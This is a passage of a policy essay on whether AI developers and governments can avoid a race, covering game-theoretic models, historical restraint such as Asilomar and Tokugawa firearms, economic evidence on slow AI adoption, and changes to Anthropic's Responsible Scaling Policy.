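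Safety work can also benefit a rival. Grace built a model in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. In one setting, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. Putting everything into safety is still that player's best choice, because making the opponent's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning with unsafe AI.

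*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of them ahead, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe more than defeat, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. If they fear catastrophe more still, both pause whatever they expect the other to do. Real rivals are rarely equal, and when one has a clear lead, it can also happen that the leader pauses while the laggard races, because cutting corners is the laggard's only chance of overtaking. A leader's restraint might therefore be rational even if it doesn't lead its rival to pause.

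### How believing in a race helps create one

Suppose the chance of catastrophe in Grace's game is 50%. A government that thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will build should hold back. If its advisers raise their estimate to 30%, it should build, although neither the technology nor the rival has changed. The rival then sees the new programme and has more reason to start its own. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) makes a similar case about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It describes the race to build superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

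Grace suspects that people hold on to the idea of a race even where the incentives do not support it, because they think it is realistic to expect the enemy to believe falsely that racing is in its interest. She also points out that if the United States would slow down if it weren't for China, China is in a great position to end the race by proposing that both slow down.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, returns to the difference between what people are doing and what would benefit them. She imagines rival cities racing to haul wooden horses through their gates, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that the cities are racing does not show that any of them should. A commenter objected that a rival's misaligned AI would not spare those who held back. This objection is close to Tan's argument, and it supports racing only if nobody can persuade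 the rival to stop.

Conitzer suggests how sensible people could drift into such a race. Two tenants share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both have always safely lit tiny candles. One day only very large candles are available, and if the house is flammable, a single one would burn it down. Each tenant still expects the other to light candles, so each might as well enjoy some too. They probably wouldn't have ended up doing this if the candles had been large from the start. Conitzer thinks AI developers may similarly expect everyone to push ahead with dangerous systems because everyone pushed ahead with weaker ones.

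Governments can strengthen the expectation by announcing it. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe how President Trump rescinded basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies and the White House then published an action plan titled "Winning the Race". A Chinese official who reads that title has reason to think America will build. Some people also benefit from talk of a race. In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace wrote that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but might matter a lot to the researchers and investors involved.

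Beliefs about the danger may be changing too. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They take this as a sign that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, though a poll of citizens is only indirect evidence of what their leaders fear.

But belief explains only part of the race. If the danger in Grace's game is below 45%, a player should build even if it trusts its rival completely. And if a government is right that its rival will never stop, saying so does not create the race.

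### Whether the future is already written

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), by the blogger natezsharpe, makes a related argument against the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. It defines AGI as AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially all domains, can act on its own for more than a month, and is faster and cheaper than people. It recommends building systems that have one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but not all three, such as a self-driving car, which is intelligent and autonomous but not general.

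The essay proposes agreeing in advance on warning signs that would justify a worldwide pause. It does not call for an immediate halt to all frontier AI, which natezsharpe considers neither feasible nor quite warranted yet. It leaves the hardest question, how to stop enough actors from building the dangerous systems anyway, "as an exercise for the reader".

Five months later, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, published the opposite view. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor. They argue that each technology depends on earlier ones and that inventors find it soon after it becomes possible.

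Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that isolated societies develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, taxes and professional armies much like those of Spain.

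Barnett and colleagues also list attempts at control that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Smugglers took British machine designs abroad despite an export ban. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues accept that many countries have restricted nuclear power, but explain that other fuels do the same job nearly as cheaply. Human cloning, they add, would take decades to bring any competitive advantage. They think the real test of restraint is a technology with quick, overwhelming benefits and no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. They expect AI to be such a technology, and they expect fully autonomous systems to outcompete tools that need a human operator, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone there to run them.

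The twin inventions are good evidence that when one actor holds back, another takes their place. If Bell had given up the telephone, the world would still have had Gray's. But nobody was trying to prevent telephones, so we can't infer from the example what a group determined to prevent them could have done. The failed bans were mostly attempts to stop other people from getting something they wanted, which is harder than declining it oneself.

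Barnett and colleagues say that a nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind, but they give no historical case of rivals forcing a society to adopt a technology. Cortés might have been a useful example. The Aztecs had no iron weapons or gunpowder, and he conquered them within about two years, with the help of smallpox and many local allies. This example supports the claim about falling behind but weakens the claim about convergence, since the two societies had not developed the same technologies on the same schedule.

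Critics also dispute the idea that nobody can steer technology. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can still influence which technologies come first. Kulveit writes in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity is poorly coordinated today but could become better at acting deliberately, and could then choose its path. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti finds it strange to call a technology inevitable when only America and China are racing to build it. Nuclear proliferation would have been easier to call inevitable when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb, but none of them has it today.

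### What happened when people held back

Grace argues that restraint is ordinary and that economic forces are weaker than people think. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to make a drug from it until 1939. The cases below involve deliberate restraint, and the dollar figures come from AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* and *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

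| Case | Value of going ahead | Could rivals see compliance? | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Probably small for a nuclear power | Hardly | Since 1969 in the US; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific priority and promising research | Mostly, in a small field that published its results | Pause of seven months, then rules that loosened over time |
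| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Large in war, small during the long peace | Mostly, within Japan | About 250 years |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year, spread across the world | Large-scale use would be hard to hide | Not deployed; taboo on research ended in 2006 |
| Nuclear power | From $1 billion to tens of billions a year in some countries | Yes | Decades in some countries |
| Covid vaccine trials that infect volunteers | Up to trillions, mostly for the public | Yes, through regulators | Until after the first vaccines were approved |

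Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, when the 25-year-old US programme had just begun to succeed, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. He also renounced toxins in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years, keeping only defensive research. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union ratified it but secretly kept a huge weapons programme, Biopreparat. *The Actual History*, on the alternate-history website Alternate Timelines, reports that the programme lasted until the early 1990s and came to light after a scientist defected in 1989.

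The United States could therefore hold back even though its main rival cheated. It had more effective weapons, as natezsharpe notes, and no commercial reason to continue. Its decision helped produce a treaty but did not stop the Soviet programme. Later attempts to add inspections also failed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran demanded an end to export controls, while the Bush administration feared that inspections would burden biodefence research and the biotechnology industry.

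Recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, is a better example of a pause that everyone kept. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) traces the pause to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In 1972 Berg joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. He planned to put the result into the living bacterium, but stopped after a colleague raised concerns. In July 1974 he chaired the committee that called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, and every laboratory complied.

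The Asilomar conference ended the pause in February 1975 and replaced it with safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding, so the laboratories it funded had a financial reason to comply, and others followed voluntarily. Some eminent scientists disagreed, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind. The rules loosened as the feared dangers did not appear, and by 2015 they restricted very little.

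Berg could not have prevented dangerous experiments just by stopping his own, but his decision was well known, and he helped to organise a pause that did prevent them. The pause was easier to organise because the field was small. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds only six historical cases that resemble AI development, and lists a small field, an obvious risk and the threat of government action among the conditions that help self-governance succeed.

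Japan shows that restraint can last for centuries and still end badly. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, ended the civil wars, restricted gun-making and largely closed the country to foreigners. They did not abolish guns, which many villagers kept for hunting and protecting crops, but they had little reason to improve them. American warships arrived in 1853 with much better weapons, and by 1868 the shogunate had fallen to opponents who then modernised the army.

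For natezsharpe, Tokugawa Japan is a cautionary tale about isolated restraint. It is also the kind of case missing from the Mechanize essay, one in which foreign powers forced a society to catch up. But that took about 250 years, because the shoguns could restrain their domestic rivals and the sea kept foreign rivals away until steamships made it easy to cross.

The AI Impacts cases involve more money. Geoengineering to cool the planet might cost $1–10 billion a year and save a thousand times that amount, yet nobody has done it on a large scale, partly because scientists and activists opposed even small experiments. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in about two years. One person was therefore pivotal in ending the restraint on research, and Berg had a similar influence in helping to start restraint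 in another case.

Countries that rejected nuclear power gave up real benefits. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, while France accepted nuclear power much more readily. Safety rules increased the cost of building American plants about tenfold. Countries that built fewer plants also learned less about building them cheaply and safely, so the restraint partly sustained itself.

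Researchers could have tested covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner. The committees that approve such trials get the blame if volunteers die but little credit for lives saved, so they tend to refuse.

AI Impacts acknowledges a serious weakness in its evidence. Most of the benefits of these technologies would have gone to the public, so it is unclear how strongly any one company or government was tempted to pursue them. A company that automates well, by contrast, keeps much of the gain. None of the cases involved both a large benefit that the restrained actor could have kept and a close rival ready to take it at once. The cases refute the claim that people always pursue valuable technologies, but they leave mostly untested the narrower claim that people always pursue technologies offering a quick, overwhelming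 advantage.

### When there is no single thing to refuse

In most of these cases, people could point to what they were refusing. A government can close a reactor, and a laboratory can cancel an experiment. In a gradual failure story, a manager buys software that recommends prices, and a year later she approves its recommendations without reading them. At some point she has handed over the decision, although the software is the same. Rivals would find this handover very hard to see. AI Impacts worries that even a data centre training a dangerous system might look like one updating a search engine.

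Small steps also make danger easy to ignore. Suppose a company can take a hundred steps towards full automation. Each is worth 0.1 to it and carries a 1.5% chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 10. The expected loss from each step is 0.15, which exceeds its value, so the company should refuse them all. But if its managers round 1.5% down to zero, they will take all hundred, and the chance of catastrophe will reach 78%. Together the steps amount to the reckless bet in Grace's game, though no single step looks like it.

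The easiest kind of coordination Grace describes relies on people knowing that something is bad for them. She remarks that the whole world manages not to eat sand without a treaty, because people know it would harm them. Good information might likewise be enough to stop people building a machine that would obviously kill them. This kind of coordination is harder in Paul Christiano's story, because people grow richer for years and may never agree that anything has gone wrong.

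Social norms can work with less agreement. Grace points out that almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among people who find them beautiful, because it is not done. A norm that a human judge must decide every prison sentence could survive similarly. But AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power and of deliberately infecting volunteers for research still cite Fukushima and the Tuskegee syphilis study, and a gradual AI failure might not cause a similarly memorable disaster until very late.

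The lack of a decisive moment also makes restraint easier in one respect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a race needs a clearly defined goal, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. A country that delegates less to AI falls behind gradually, so it may have time to watch its rivals and change its mind. Tan's result therefore fits gradual stories poorly, because it assumes that whoever finishes second gets almost nothing. Roussel and colleagues also find that a mutual pause becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks. But each small loss also gives the country another reason to delegate a little more.

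Conitzer suggests that where the technology does not create a sharp decision, people can create one by agreeing on a red line. The scientists who called for the 1974 moratorium did this when they named the types of experiment they wanted stopped. For delegation to AI, a red line might forbid companies from letting an AI system appoint directors or move large sums without a named person's approval. A tired director could still approve everything, but she would have a clear point at which she could refuse.

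## What slower adoption of AI has cost firms and countries

A company that requires a named person to approve important decisions will work more slowly than competitors that let AI decide. In the stories of gradual failure, such a company soon loses its market, but the stories include no estimate of how large its disadvantage is. Economists have begun to measure what firms gain from AI, and have long studied how far a firm can lag behind its competitors and stay in business.

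### How long inefficient firms survive

*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) surveys research on how much output producers get from their inputs. In the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured labour, capital and materials. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one. So an American factory can stay open while using nearly twice the inputs its best competitors need for the same output.

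Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, estimated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India if labour and capital moved between plants as freely as they do in the United States. Inefficient firms apparently survive more easily in some economies than in others.

Part of the gap may not be real. Bils, Klenow and Ruane warn that errors in the data can look like differences between plants. Most data also record revenue rather than the quantity of goods, so a plant with few local competitors can seem productive because it charges more.

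The productivity gap between the best and worst plants persists, but the plants at the bottom change. In the studies Syverson surveyed, about 60 to 80% of a plant's productivity lead or lag remains a year later. A plant that is 20% behind the average this year will typically be 12–16% behind next year and about 2–7% behind in five years, if it survives. More productive plants are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have examined. Most laggards therefore catch up or close, while other plants fall behind. A firm that refused on principle to use AI would be an unusual laggard, because it would have ruled out an obvious way of catching up.

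### What adopters have gained

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, they reported a gain of 0.29% and expected 1.4% over the next three years. American executives expected about 2.3%.

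Two other studies have similar findings. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms had adopted AI widely but not deeply, mainly by buying subscriptions, and suspect that revenue gains are still to come. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that 5.7% of these large listed American companies had adopted AI deeply by 2025, up from 1% in 2022, and that adoption had no significant link with revenue per employee.

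Holding back from AI can hurt a firm even when the firms that adopt it report small gains. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs with AI and then lowers its prices, none of them will see much change in sales per employee, but a firm that had kept its old costs would be in trouble. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes shops that buy the same recommendation software as their competitors to avoid falling behind, although it gives them no advantage. To measure the harm from not adopting AI, researchers have to compare firms that adopted it with firms that did not.

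Even sorting firms into these two groups is difficult. The US Census Bureau's survey, reported in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared this with 78% in a survey of executives, and explained that the higher figure gives more weight to firms with more employees. But weighting the Census figure the same way raises it only to 32%, so the surveys must also differ in their respondents or methods. In one study that Castellacci cites, 7% of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, and 17% said they used it for at least one business function.

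Better-run firms tend to adopt AI first, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would overstate AI's benefits. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to avoid this problem using data on more than 12,000 European and American firms. They used adoption rates among similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI, then measured how productivity varied with predicted adoption. They concluded that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%, mostly in medium and large firms, without reducing employment. This estimate would be biased if something else, such as a boom in particular industries, raised both American adoption and European productivity.

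A French comparison that Castellacci cites found a smaller productivity penalty for not buying AI than for not developing it. After researchers accounted for better firms adopting AI first, firms that had developed their own AI were still more productive than others, but firms that had bought it were not.

The evidence on growth is more favourable to adopters:

- Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, matched 21,559 American firms' AI spending to their workforce records. The heaviest spenders increased employment by about 10% after adopting AI, while light spenders saw no significant change. The spending data came from Ramp, a payments company where two of the three researchers work.
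- Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, reported JPMorganChase Institute data on 124,000 small businesses. The $47,000 is the gain in the first year, and businesses at least eight years old gained nothing.
- The Census survey found that firms using AI for more purposes also performed better commercially.

A firm that expects to grow may spend more on AI for that reason, so these figures probably overstate what a similar firm would lose by holding back.

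One of the largest effects comes from a Chinese e-commerce platform that in 2024 built AI into the software its merchants used to run their shops. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared small merchants that used the AI with similar merchants that did not, before and after adoption. Adopters' monthly sales rose by 51.6%. They also found that AI expanded the market and did not merely move sales from one merchant to another, so a merchant that held back was partly missing out on new business. In Andrew Critch's production web, by contrast, the automated firms take away business that cautious firms already have.

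Experiments can rule out that better firms simply chose AI, because researchers decide at random who gets help. Researchers at INSEAD and the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard gave 515 fast-growing startups access to leading AI models and technical training. They also showed a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. That group found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, was 18% more likely to acquire paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Every startup had the same tools, so the experiment measured the value of knowing where to use AI, and firms without that knowledge can evidently fall far behind even when they have AI.

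*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a trial in which researchers gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers could not detect an average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who were already doing well gained from the advice, while those who were struggling did worse with it.

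### How soon a penalty of this size would matter

Suppose a firm as productive as Syverson's 90th-percentile plant never adopts AI, while its closest competitors pull ahead at a steady rate. The table shows how long the firm would take to fall as far behind them as the 10th-percentile plant is behind the 90th. The first two rates come from Yotzov and colleagues' survey, and the other two are hypothetical.

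| How fast competitors pull ahead | Years to fall that far behind |
|---|---|
| 1.4% every three years (the average gain executives expect) | 140 |
| 7.5% every three years (the value the survey gives to a "large" gain) | 27 |
| 10% a year | 7 |
| 30% a year | 2.5 |

The comparison is rough, because the survey asked about sales per employee and Syverson's ratio covers all inputs. Still, the difference between 140 years and seven is so large that even considerable error would not eliminate it. If the executives' forecasts are right, most firms that hold back have time to lobby for common rules or bargain with competitors.

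However, a firm can go bankrupt well before it becomes one of the least efficient in its industry. A supermarket with sales of 100 might have costs of 97, of which wages make up 30%. If AI makes its competitors' workers 4% more productive, as in Aldasoro and colleagues' estimate, their costs fall by about 1.1. If they cut prices by the same amount and the supermarket has to match them, its profit falls from 3 to 1.9. Two more improvements of the same size would leave it making a loss. A software company that makes a profit of 30 on sales of 100 could hold out much longer.

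### Using AI for tasks and letting it decide

Nearly all of this evidence is about firms that use AI to help with tasks. In the Census survey, the most common uses of generative AI were writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Two thirds of the firms that used AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and only 2% had cut jobs because of it. FM magazine's *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that half of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey of companies said AI helped them make better decisions, which means a person still made the decision.

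The gradual failure stories depend on companies letting AI choose suppliers, set prices or hire people without anyone reviewing the choices. Researchers have measured very little about this kind of delegation. Only four of the 44 firm studies that Castellacci reviewed recorded what the firms used AI for. He does not treat AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, as a separate category, partly because they are "not yet well documented and studied".

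The most useful study would compare firms that use the same AI but differ in whether the AI or a person makes the decisions. None of the surveys and experiments above makes this comparison. Such a study would settle how to interpret the earlier savings calculation, in which an actor could bear growing 4% more slowly than its rivals but not 50% more slowly.

Evidence about how AI helps with individual tasks may be a poor guide to the value of delegating work to it. Suppose an employee takes ten minutes to assess an insurance claim. AI can assess it in one minute, but the employee needs another five to check the result. As long as AI makes too many mistakes to go unchecked, every insurer needs six minutes, and one that promises always to check is at no disadvantage. Once AI is reliable enough for its competitors to stop checking, they need one minute and the cautious insurer still needs six,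 so it suddenly falls behind without having changed anything.

The small penalties for slow adoption today do not show that later ones will be small. In these studies, AI speeds up parts of jobs in organisations run by people, while firms in the production web story replace their entire staff. Yotzov and colleagues also finished their survey in January 2026, long before the leading models of that autumn came out. The evidence does count against the idea that firms can no longer hold back. Most could still keep people in charge of important decisions at little cost, and a common rule would cost least to adopt while that remains true.

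### A month without ChatGPT

Countries rarely give up a technology suddenly enough for researchers to measure the effect, but Italy did in 2023. On 31 March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Hardly anyone had expected the order, and it had nothing to do with the state of the economy, so researchers could compare Italy with its neighbours before and after the ban.

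The first results suggested a sharp but short-lived drop in output. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

A year later Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced Italian programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first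 two working days after the ban. ChatGPT was often wrong about code in 2023, and beginners may have lost more time to its mistakes than it saved them.

Neither result is much evidence of how a country would do without AI, because the ban only made ChatGPT harder to use for a month. Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, and many could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

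*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied Italian listed companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, these companies lost around 9% of their value relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Smaller and newer Italian companies lost the most. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

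A month without ChatGPT cannot have cost these companies 9% of their value directly. A company worth 20 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.4% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors may have feared that Italy or the European Union would restrict AI for years. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which is consistent with that fear but also with a decline that had little to do with the ban. The abstract of their published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), omits the fall in share prices and concentrates on financial analysts. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

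The Italian case therefore gives early evidence of the harm people expected from restrictions, but much less evidence of the harm restrictions actually did. It cannot test Paul Christiano's claim that states that slow down AI will fall behind economically and militarily, because four weeks is too short for a state to fall behind. The expectation of falling behind can still influence governments. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, warned within days that the country would fall behind the rest of Europe.

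### Whether governments loosen their rules to keep up

In version 1c of Critch's story, countries with strict rules relax them after seeing others grow faster. The European Union recently did something similar, but before it had seen anyone grow much faster because of AI. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or assess loans. One duty is to keep these systems under human oversight, so the law directly affects delegation.

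Companies were supposed to comply with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which Euronews (2025) described as part of a plan to simplify the EU's digital rules. According to the law firm Cooley, the amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. It moves the deadline to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

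Fear of falling behind probably played some part. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in an influential 2024 report that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. A more practical reason was that companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would tell them how to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. The amendments also made the law stricter in places. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited uses of AI and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office.

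Europe has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, whereas the strict countries in Critch's story abandon theirs. This difference will matter less if Europe delays again. The sixteen-month delay is also long enough for a bank to rebuild its lending around AI decisions, and a regulator may find it harder to restore human oversight than to have kept it.

In the United States, much of the pressure on strict states has come from the federal government. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to stop states enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In the order, Trump argued that differing state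 rules would hold the country back in a race with its adversaries.

The states responded differently. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then in 2025 postponed its start from February to June 2026. California and New York enacted new safety rules for the largest AI developers in the second half of 2025, after the Senate vote. Competition between states does not explain this pattern well, since California has the most AI companies to lose. It may be able to regulate them because they are reluctant to leave its engineers and investors.

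Strict rules can also spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in Europe has to follow European rules there, and often finds it easier to follow them everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rules, as Brazil did when it modelled its 2018 data protection law on the EU's. The AI Act is designed to work this way, because it applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, similarly places extra duties on "high-impact" systems.

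Italy's ban on ChatGPT is a small example. To get ChatGPT back into the country, OpenAI introduced age checks and let people object to the use of their data for training, and it extended the new rights to users across Europe. Italy acted alone, and no rival country took its place by offering OpenAI looser terms, because OpenAI wanted customers in Italy as well as elsewhere. Strict rules did delay Europeans' access to Google's competing chatbot, Bard, which did not launch in the EU until July 2023.

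This kind of influence depends on selling a product in the strict country, and it works less well for delegating decisions to AI. European rules can apply to an American AI system that a German bank uses to assess loans, but not to an American bank that lets the same system decide on loans to Americans. If this makes the American bank cheaper and faster, it can compete with the German bank in other countries, where European rules on human oversight apply to neither bank's customers.

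## What happened when AI developers held back

Restraint might spread between AI companies, as strict rules sometimes spread between countries. A developer that holds back may lead its rivals to do the same, or it may just lose customers to a rival with an equivalent product. AI developers have held back often enough since 2021 to provide some evidence on which is more common. Most held back for only weeks or months, and usually from training or selling a model, not from letting AI make decisions.

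### Chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

Google described a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but let very few people outside the company use it. Managers worried that it would state falsehoods or offend people, and thought Google had more reputation to lose than a startup. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left that year and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022. It used Claude for safety research instead of selling it, and later explained that it had not wanted to speed up AI progress.

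OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million users within about two months. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Two days later, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after people noticed a factual mistake in an advertisement for Bard. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

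Anthropic held back Claude in the summer of 2022, but its rival OpenAI filled the gap, and nobody copied the restraint. OpenAI could hardly have copied it, because Anthropic had kept quiet about what it was holding back. Anthropic's choice may still have delayed the start of the commercial race by several months.

Anthropic and Google fell behind OpenAI after holding back, but by October 2026 Anthropic had caught up and Google was close behind. Both companies had the money to catch up, which most firms in the production web would not have.

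### A policy that rivals copied

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If a model was about to reach the next level and the protections were not ready, the company would pause.

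Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the clearest case of rivals following one developer's example. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union also drew on these frameworks in their AI laws.

Anthropic's example was easy to follow. In 2023 no model was near the more dangerous levels, so companies could promise to pause without having to do so at the time. Each company could also choose its own thresholds. Governments were pressing for such policies too, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. We can't tell how many would have done so because of Anthropic's example alone.

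The promise also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace to a footnote in the original policy. The footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

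### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer implied that the company would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

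The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic's own plans include logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for problems, and running ambitious security projects. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody could use the model to cause a catastrophe, including spies backed by a powerful state and the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to following the industry-wide recommendations.

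It does commit to some of them in certain circumstances. The table summarises the competitor clauses in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
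| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

No row in the table covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, although it says it would strongly consider it. The old promise to pause seemed to cover this case, which is also the one in the production web story.

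Because the clause about careful competitors uses the word "all," one careless company with a highly capable model is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

These conditions may soon matter in practice. A model counts as highly capable if it passes the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which a model can reach by doubling the pace of AI progress. In a 10 November filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It was uncertain about its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but did not think that model had met the threshold. But Anthropic was level with OpenAI in October, so it can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model.

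After describing a developer that pauses while careless rivals carry on, Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen" but says it looks likely enough to prepare for. The sentence appears in both the February and July versions. Anthropic therefore changed its promise because of a forecast about its rivals, before any of them had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

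### GovAI's criticisms

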